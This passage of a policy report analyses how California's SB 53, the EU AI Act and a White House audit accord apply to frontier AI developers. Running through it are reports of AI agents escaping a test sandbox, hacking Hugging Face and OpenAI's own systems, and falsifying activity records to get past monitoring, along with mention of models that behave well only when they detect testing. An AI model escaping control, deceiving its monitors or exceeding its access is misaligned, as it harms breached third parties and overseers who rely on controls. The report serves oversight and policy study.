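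These conditions bind OpenAI more firmly than its Preparedness Framework does. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes the deal as a binding agreement. OpenAI can't quietly edit an agreement it signed with a law-enforcement official, who can take the company to court. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could withdraw the pause commitment after only consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

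However, OpenAI could have followed every condition in the agreement and still lost control of its agents. The agreement mostly settles who makes safety decisions and whose interests those people must consider. It doesn't set standards for how strong a sandbox must be or how closely staff must watch a test. The power to halt a release was also no use in July, because OpenAI, by its own account, never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack.

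That may be why Bonta's two claims don't include breach of the agreement, although the Unfair Competition Law also gives him penalties that an ordinary contract claim wouldn't. Only the attorneys general can enforce the conditions, so the public depends on officials who approved the restructuring and may be reluctant to find fault with it. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Six months later Bonta sued both entities in the structure he had approved.

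### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

The California Attorney General makes a similar criticism in the complaint, blaming the attack on a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. A bad culture isn't unlawful in itself, and Robinson's opinion of it proves neither of the state's claims. What he knows could be more useful to the state, because he was responsible for documents in which OpenAI told the public how safe its models were. The state's lawyers will want to ask him what staff knew about the escapes when they wrote those documents, and whether anyone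 removed a warning.

California also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta has invited anyone with relevant information to contact his office. A confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from answering questions under a subpoena, though former employees sometimes worry that it prevents them from talking.

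## Laws in California and the European Union on published safety frameworks

California sued OpenAI under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance that are much older than the AI industry. Since 1 January 2026 it has also had a law written for AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of the most capable models since August 2025, and the EU has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Under both laws, a company still writes its own safety framework, but officials can question the company about it and, in some cases, seek a penalty if the company breaks its own rules.

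### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. But a company now breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, even if nobody is hurt.

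The duty covers only catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Halden's promise about pharmacists and OpenAI's rules on self-harm would fall outside the law.

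When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. According to a California Legislature analysis, a late amendment removed the internal assessments from the public disclosure rules.

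SB 53 also prohibits AI companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't. Injured people receive none of the penalty money. They can still sue for negligence, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, and they could use a company's breach of its framework as evidence.

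### Protection for employees who report problems

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a term the law defines narrowly. The final amendments removed protection for contractors. The law protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not those who go to a newspaper.

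The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The second ground is easier to use because, if a company promises a test in its framework and skips it, the employee can report the breach without having to show that the model was dangerous. Employees have much less to report under this ground when the framework is vague.

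An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to retaliation such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and, in most cases, share the reports with directors every quarter. California's general whistleblower law still covers employees in other jobs.

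### How a company can lawfully weaken a promise

Suppose Halden is large enough to be covered and its framework promises four weeks of outside testing for biological-weapons risks before each release. It wants to cut this to one week. It would have to take these steps:

1. Approve the change by whatever procedure its framework lays down. If the framework requires a board vote, the chief executive can't make the change alone.
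2. Keep testing for four weeks until the change takes effect.
3. Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of making the change.
4. Report truthfully, when it releases its next model, how far outside testers were involved.
5. Stop telling anyone that it tests for four weeks.

Halden doesn't need outside approval for the change, and its stated reason doesn't have to be a good one. For example, it could write that four weeks of testing delayed its products too much. Halden also makes the initial judgment about whether the change is "material", a term SB 53 doesn't define.

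The public may not hear about the change for 30 days, and the law doesn't specify whether Halden can release a model under the one-week rule before it publishes the change. A cautious lawyer would tell Halden to publish first, because the state could argue that the framework on the website still applied.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of violating it. In early February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said the framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

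OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

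The ambiguity may give OpenAI only limited protection. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI would therefore have to persuade a judge that its reading was correct, although an honest misunderstanding might reduce the penalty. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

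OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing a short justification. If its clarification narrowed the original promise, the change was arguably a material modification that belonged in the framework. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and by early December it had apparently brought no SB 53 case over the release.

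The Midas Project made a further accusation in September that depends less on interpretation. OpenAI had said in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, that it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it one of three tiers for each risk. The risks were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the reports on the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra.

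OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI had rated Astra Critical under the framework. It is a poor answer for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the framework doesn't assess, and for manipulation, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in 2025. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but it would then have to explain why it left them out of reports that are supposed to summarise its assessments and their results.

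Even a successful case might cost OpenAI little. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counted separately.

### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attack on Hugging Face was a critical safety incident in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 defines the term as any of four specific kinds of incident.

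| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is reported to have been hurt |
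| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and so demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The words "causing death or bodily injury" did most of the work. Without them, the third alternative would have covered the attack easily.

SB 53 does not clearly exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reports that it expressly does. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. A state lawyer could argue that the agents that falsified their activity records were deceiving OpenAI to defeat its monitoring. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated materially greater catastrophic risk, which would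 be difficult because the falsifications METR found were minor.

The public would have learned little from a report to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work isn't finished.

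In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack but not agents that break into only the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents also did, so OpenAI proposed separate cybersecurity rules for those. A broader duty to report any loss of control would be simpler and would give the state earlier warnings.

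### The European rules

The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if its developer trained it with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

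The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. It's voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

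A company that signs the EU's code of practice promises to write a framework that defines tiers of risk, explains which risks the company considers acceptable and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The company must keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art". At least once a year after releasing a model, it must assess whether the framework is adequate and record any failures to follow it. California's SB 53 also requires an annual review, but it doesn't require companies to record their own breaches.

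The Code requires a changelog for every update, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. The company must give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, within five business days of approving the update internally. If Halden had signed the Code, the AI Office would have learned about the cut to one week of testing well before California's 30 days ran out. The office could have objected that one week was below the state of the art.

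The public may see less of a company's framework in the European Union than in California. In the EU, companies have to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California requires companies to publish the framework itself, apart from redactions they have to justify.

The Code's definition of a reportable incident is much wider than California's. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A cyberattack like the one on Hugging Face would have to be reported within five days if the European rules apply to models in testing.

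### What the AI Office has enforced so far

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). As Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, the delay doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. But models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

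The Commission can demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Employees can report violations through a confidential online tool.

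On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. A company can be fined for a misleading answer.

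In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Between May and July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used the site to store results and leave one another tips. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

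The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information about the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Both companies replied on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*).

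Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against the two companies that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson saying the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission hasn't fined either company.

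Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission might also argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

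The Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, than over the unreleased model behind most of the attack. The Act's duty to reduce systemic risk covers risks from a model's development, and companies that signed the Code accepted that they should manage risk before release. But a voluntary code can't override an exemption in the Act. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption covers unreleased models, European regulators will have little power over a model during the months when only its developer can use it.

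The AI Office also has few people for the job. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that pressed for early enforcement, wants the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

### New York and the federal government

Before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, MultiState (2025) suggested that similar laws in two large states might be harder for the federal government to displace. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The original bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act drops that ban and instead requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. It has a stricter reporting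 rule than SB 53, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Federal action doesn't appear to have displaced either law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress could override the states, and by its own terms SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. In September 2026 OpenAI was still telling reporters that it complied with SB 53.

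### A duty to list every change

Neither California's justification nor Europe's changelog has to identify each commitment that changed. Zhu found that most material changes can't be identified from companies' own accounts, and proposes that developers list each changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. Halden, for example, might list its commitment to outside testing for biological risks as weaker because it reduced the testing from four weeks to one.

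This would take a company very little effort, since somebody there has already made the edits. It would also help auditors, who would otherwise treat the latest text as the standard and miss any promises the company had removed. In Europe, the AI Office already receives every update from the companies that signed the Code, so it could check the lists or make its own.

It is hard to decide which changes matter and whether they strengthen or weaken the framework. A company that replaces four weeks of testing by one firm with two weeks by three firms could honestly call this an improvement. A redline published beside the list of changes would let readers judge for themselves. California's ban on misleading statements would probably cover the list too, so a company that left out an embarrassing change could face a penalty.

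The duty should also cover commitments that move between documents, and companies should have to keep old versions online. Zhu found that the changelog in Anthropic's legally required compliance framework describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the company's account of what changed.

Publishing a list before a change takes effect wouldn't prevent a company from weakening a promise, but it would give employees, customers and officials time to object. California's rule lets a company explain the change up to 30 days afterwards.

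### Whether binding frameworks reward vague promises

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one. If Halden promises four weeks of outside testing and does three, it can be fined. If it promises to use outside testers "where appropriate", a violation would be almost impossible to prove. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

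Companies can also keep their ambitious promises in a separate document from the framework they write for regulators, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. This lets a company set itself a difficult goal without risking a penalty for falling short. But readers may assume that the better-known document is the binding one. If the company can choose which document the law applies to, the attorney general can enforce only the promises in that document.

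There is little sign so far that SB 53 has made companies retreat from their safety commitments faster. Before it took effect, 78 per cent of the material changes Zhu traced in existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72 per cent afterwards. The comparison covers only a few revisions and mostly leaves out the separate compliance documents, where the incentive to promise less should be strongest. However, OpenAI's compliance framework covers loss of control, which its older framework reportedly doesn't, perhaps because Europe's Code requires risk tiers.

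The European approach deals with the incentive better, at least as written. A company that signs the Code can't satisfy it with a deliberately empty framework, because the framework has to be state-of-the-art and the AI Office can ask why it isn't. But the Code defines best practice by what developers accept, so the standard could fall if they all lowered their precautions together. A judge applying *The T.J. Hooper* could still find the whole industry careless, but only after somebody had been hurt. To prevent that, legislators would have to write minimum precautions into the law, such as outside testing before release, and update them as the models change.

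## The White House accord and independent audits

California's legislators dropped yearly outside audits from SB 53 before they passed it. In September 2026 President Trump, who opposes new AI regulation, got Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to promise outside audits without a law. Their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence.) A good auditor could tell outsiders whether a company does what it promises in its safety framework, which they can rarely find out for themselves. It is much less certain whether the accord will produce such auditors.

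### What the companies signed

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and gets problems fixed.
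3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks have long used a similar arrangement. It addresses a weakness seen at OpenAI, where staff caught agents escaping from a test, cleaned up, and missed the next escape two days later. If a board committee had received a report on the first escape, it might have asked why the tests were still running.

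But the promised audit is narrow. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what it intends, so if Halden deleted its pharmacists' check before the auditor arrived, the auditor could truthfully report that every remaining control worked.

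The companies also left out most of what would make the promise enforceable. They agreed on no penalties and didn't settle who chooses the auditors or which standards apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. They didn't promise to publish the findings, and the only reader they named for the auditor's report is a committee of the company's own board. They didn't define "independent", so a firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer might still be allowed to audit it.

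Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own (Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

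If a company broke the accord and falsely told the public that an independent auditor had approved its controls, officials could still sue it for deception under consumer-protection law, and California's attorney general could probably use SB 53 as well. The board committee also creates a legal risk for directors. Shareholders who accuse a board of ignoring warnings usually struggle to prove that the warnings reached it, but an auditor's report addressed to a committee of directors would be very good proof.

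### The deadlines set in December

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other senior members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. The group must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing at the time that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

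The accord itself set no deadlines, but the group and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting.

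The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably use, which is an odd sequence. It could work well if the auditors help write demanding standards, but it could also let each company write standards it already meets. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Anthropic has publicly done the most so far. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, the non-profit that also investigated the Hugging Face attack, were working inside the company with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he supports giving evaluators that kind of access. But according to Reuters (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*), both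 companies had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

### How companies kept their promises of 2023

The White House has tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight promises to President Biden. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish their models' limits, research the risks to society, and use AI to help address major social problems.

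The 2023 list was broader than the accord and had more signatories. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026, while xAI signed only in 2026. The accord goes further on oversight, because the outside testing promised in 2023 was meant to find flaws in models, not to check whether the company's own controls worked.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and co-authors turned the eight promises into a detailed scoring guide and scored each of the 16 companies on what it had publicly disclosed doing. The average was just over half the available marks. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the companies that had signed first generally did better than those that joined later.

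Companies scored worst by far on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and zeros for 11 of the 16. The researchers scored what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that kept quiet about it would also get zero. Companies have a decent excuse for keeping quiet, since a detailed description of their defences would help a thief.

The best argument for auditors is that if the public can't safely see the evidence, someone trustworthy has to look at it on the public's behalf. Wang and co-authors recommend that companies disclose how they meet each promise in a form that others can verify. By that standard, the accord is a step backwards in one respect, because its signatories have to tell only their own directors.

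### What a useful audit needs

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose that outsiders check whether a developer is following its own framework. They set out minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in who does the review, what the reviewer sees and how much the public learns. Even the minimal version would give an auditor a fixed text to work from, which the accord doesn't. But a company with a vague framework would pass easily, which is also the main weakness of SB 53.

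*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is more demanding. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing. He and his co-authors want auditors to verify a company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company gives them. At the fourth, they verify continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. This level might be enough for a treaty between rival governments. Brundage and his co-authors recommend the first level for frontier developers in general, and the second level soon for the most advanced.

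Grading would prevent a common confusion about what "independently audited" means. The phrase could describe two people reading a report for a week or a team spending a year inside the company, and the accord's signatories could keep their promise with either.

The other obvious problem is who pays the auditor. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people recheck some of the readings. Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading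 as within the limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the payment and how much from the rechecking. Judging whether an AI model is safe is also much harder than measuring smoke, which probably makes the problem worse for AI. An auditor who wants to please a client has more room to do so when the evidence is open to interpretation.

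Audits of American companies' accounts follow a compromise in which the company pays its auditor, but the board's audit committee must hire the auditor and a public body inspects the auditor's work. The accord's signatories gave their board committees the auditors' reports but didn't require the committees to choose the auditors.

An auditor may be liable for careless work. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval, and a California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for endorsing them carelessly. Someone hurt by a model might try a similar claim against an auditor that had publicly certified the model. The claim would be very difficult if the auditor had reported only to the AI company's board, because customers could not have relied on a report they had not seen.

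Finding competent auditors is harder than finding independent ones. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only if it detects that it is being tested (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). Few people outside the AI developers have that skill. Trump's officials distrusted the established evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement with many supporters who want AI development to slow down. Eastland reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". An accounting firm wouldn't have those ties, but it might not notice when a model behaved well only during tests.

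### METR's review inside Anthropic

The best example so far of an independent audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI itself. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

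METR's central estimate was that the pace on well-specified tasks had doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR gave this little weight because people had answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

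Access mattered most when METR compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public Risk Report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its main estimate was just under two, and it added that exceeding two "seems plausible". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. But Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

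The difference matters because Anthropic's duties depend partly on thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further after reading her colleagues' work and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. The public report alone did not contain enough information to make that case.

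The public still can't check METR's assessment for itself. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. It wrote that the public must therefore rely on its judgment "more than we consider ideal" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

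Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give rivals a "road map" for going faster too, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. That's a serious reason, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. McCandlish helps to approve the company's Risk Reports as its Responsible Scaling Officer, so he isn't well placed to settle which reason mattered more. A regulator with the right to read the full report could, but no American law requires that one automatically receive it.

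METR has worked at Anthropic on three different sets of terms, and they show how much the word "independent" can cover.

| METR's work | What it could see | What Anthropic could do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Risk Report's section on misalignment, published 20 October | Only the internal Risk Report | Veto publication or redact anything |
| Assessment of research speed, published 5 November | Internal data, unreleased models' results and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
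| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Redact only narrow categories agreed in advance; METR can publicly dispute the cuts |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the first review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But a veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because reviewers know what the company would refuse. The embedded team's terms are clearly the best of the three. SecureBio still works on terms like the first and needs Anthropic's permission to publish (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

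The embedded team may be too small. Anthropic compares it to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of rotating examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A larger difference is that bank examiners work for a government that can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR works for nobody with that power and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

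METR is funded by donations, which avoids the problem that Duflo and colleagues found, but its free access to the companies' models makes it slightly dependent on their goodwill. Still, its conclusions about Anthropic don't read like an attempt to please the company. Two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares, METR said that the public Risk Report understated the acceleration.

### Proposals to make audits compulsory

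In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to test frontier models and keep unsafe ones off the market, as it does with cars, aircraft and drugs. Anthropic has since proposed three versions of such a law, which differ on the most important points.

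| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer | At least one evaluator with no financial ties to it | Evaluators who need no licence | Government agencies or testers they license, plus embedded evaluators |
| Power to block a model | An agency can block risky models | The government must first show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The government can block release, and also training or internal use, through an administrative process |
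| State laws | Congress overrides them only with rules at least as strict | Congress overrides some of them | States can go beyond a federal minimum |

The June framework had the best answer to the problem of money. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed rating evaluators and having a system assign them, to prevent companies from picking the most lenient auditor ("evaluator shopping"). This is close to the approach that worked in Gujarat.

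Anthropic circulated the October draft privately in Congress until Politico published it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

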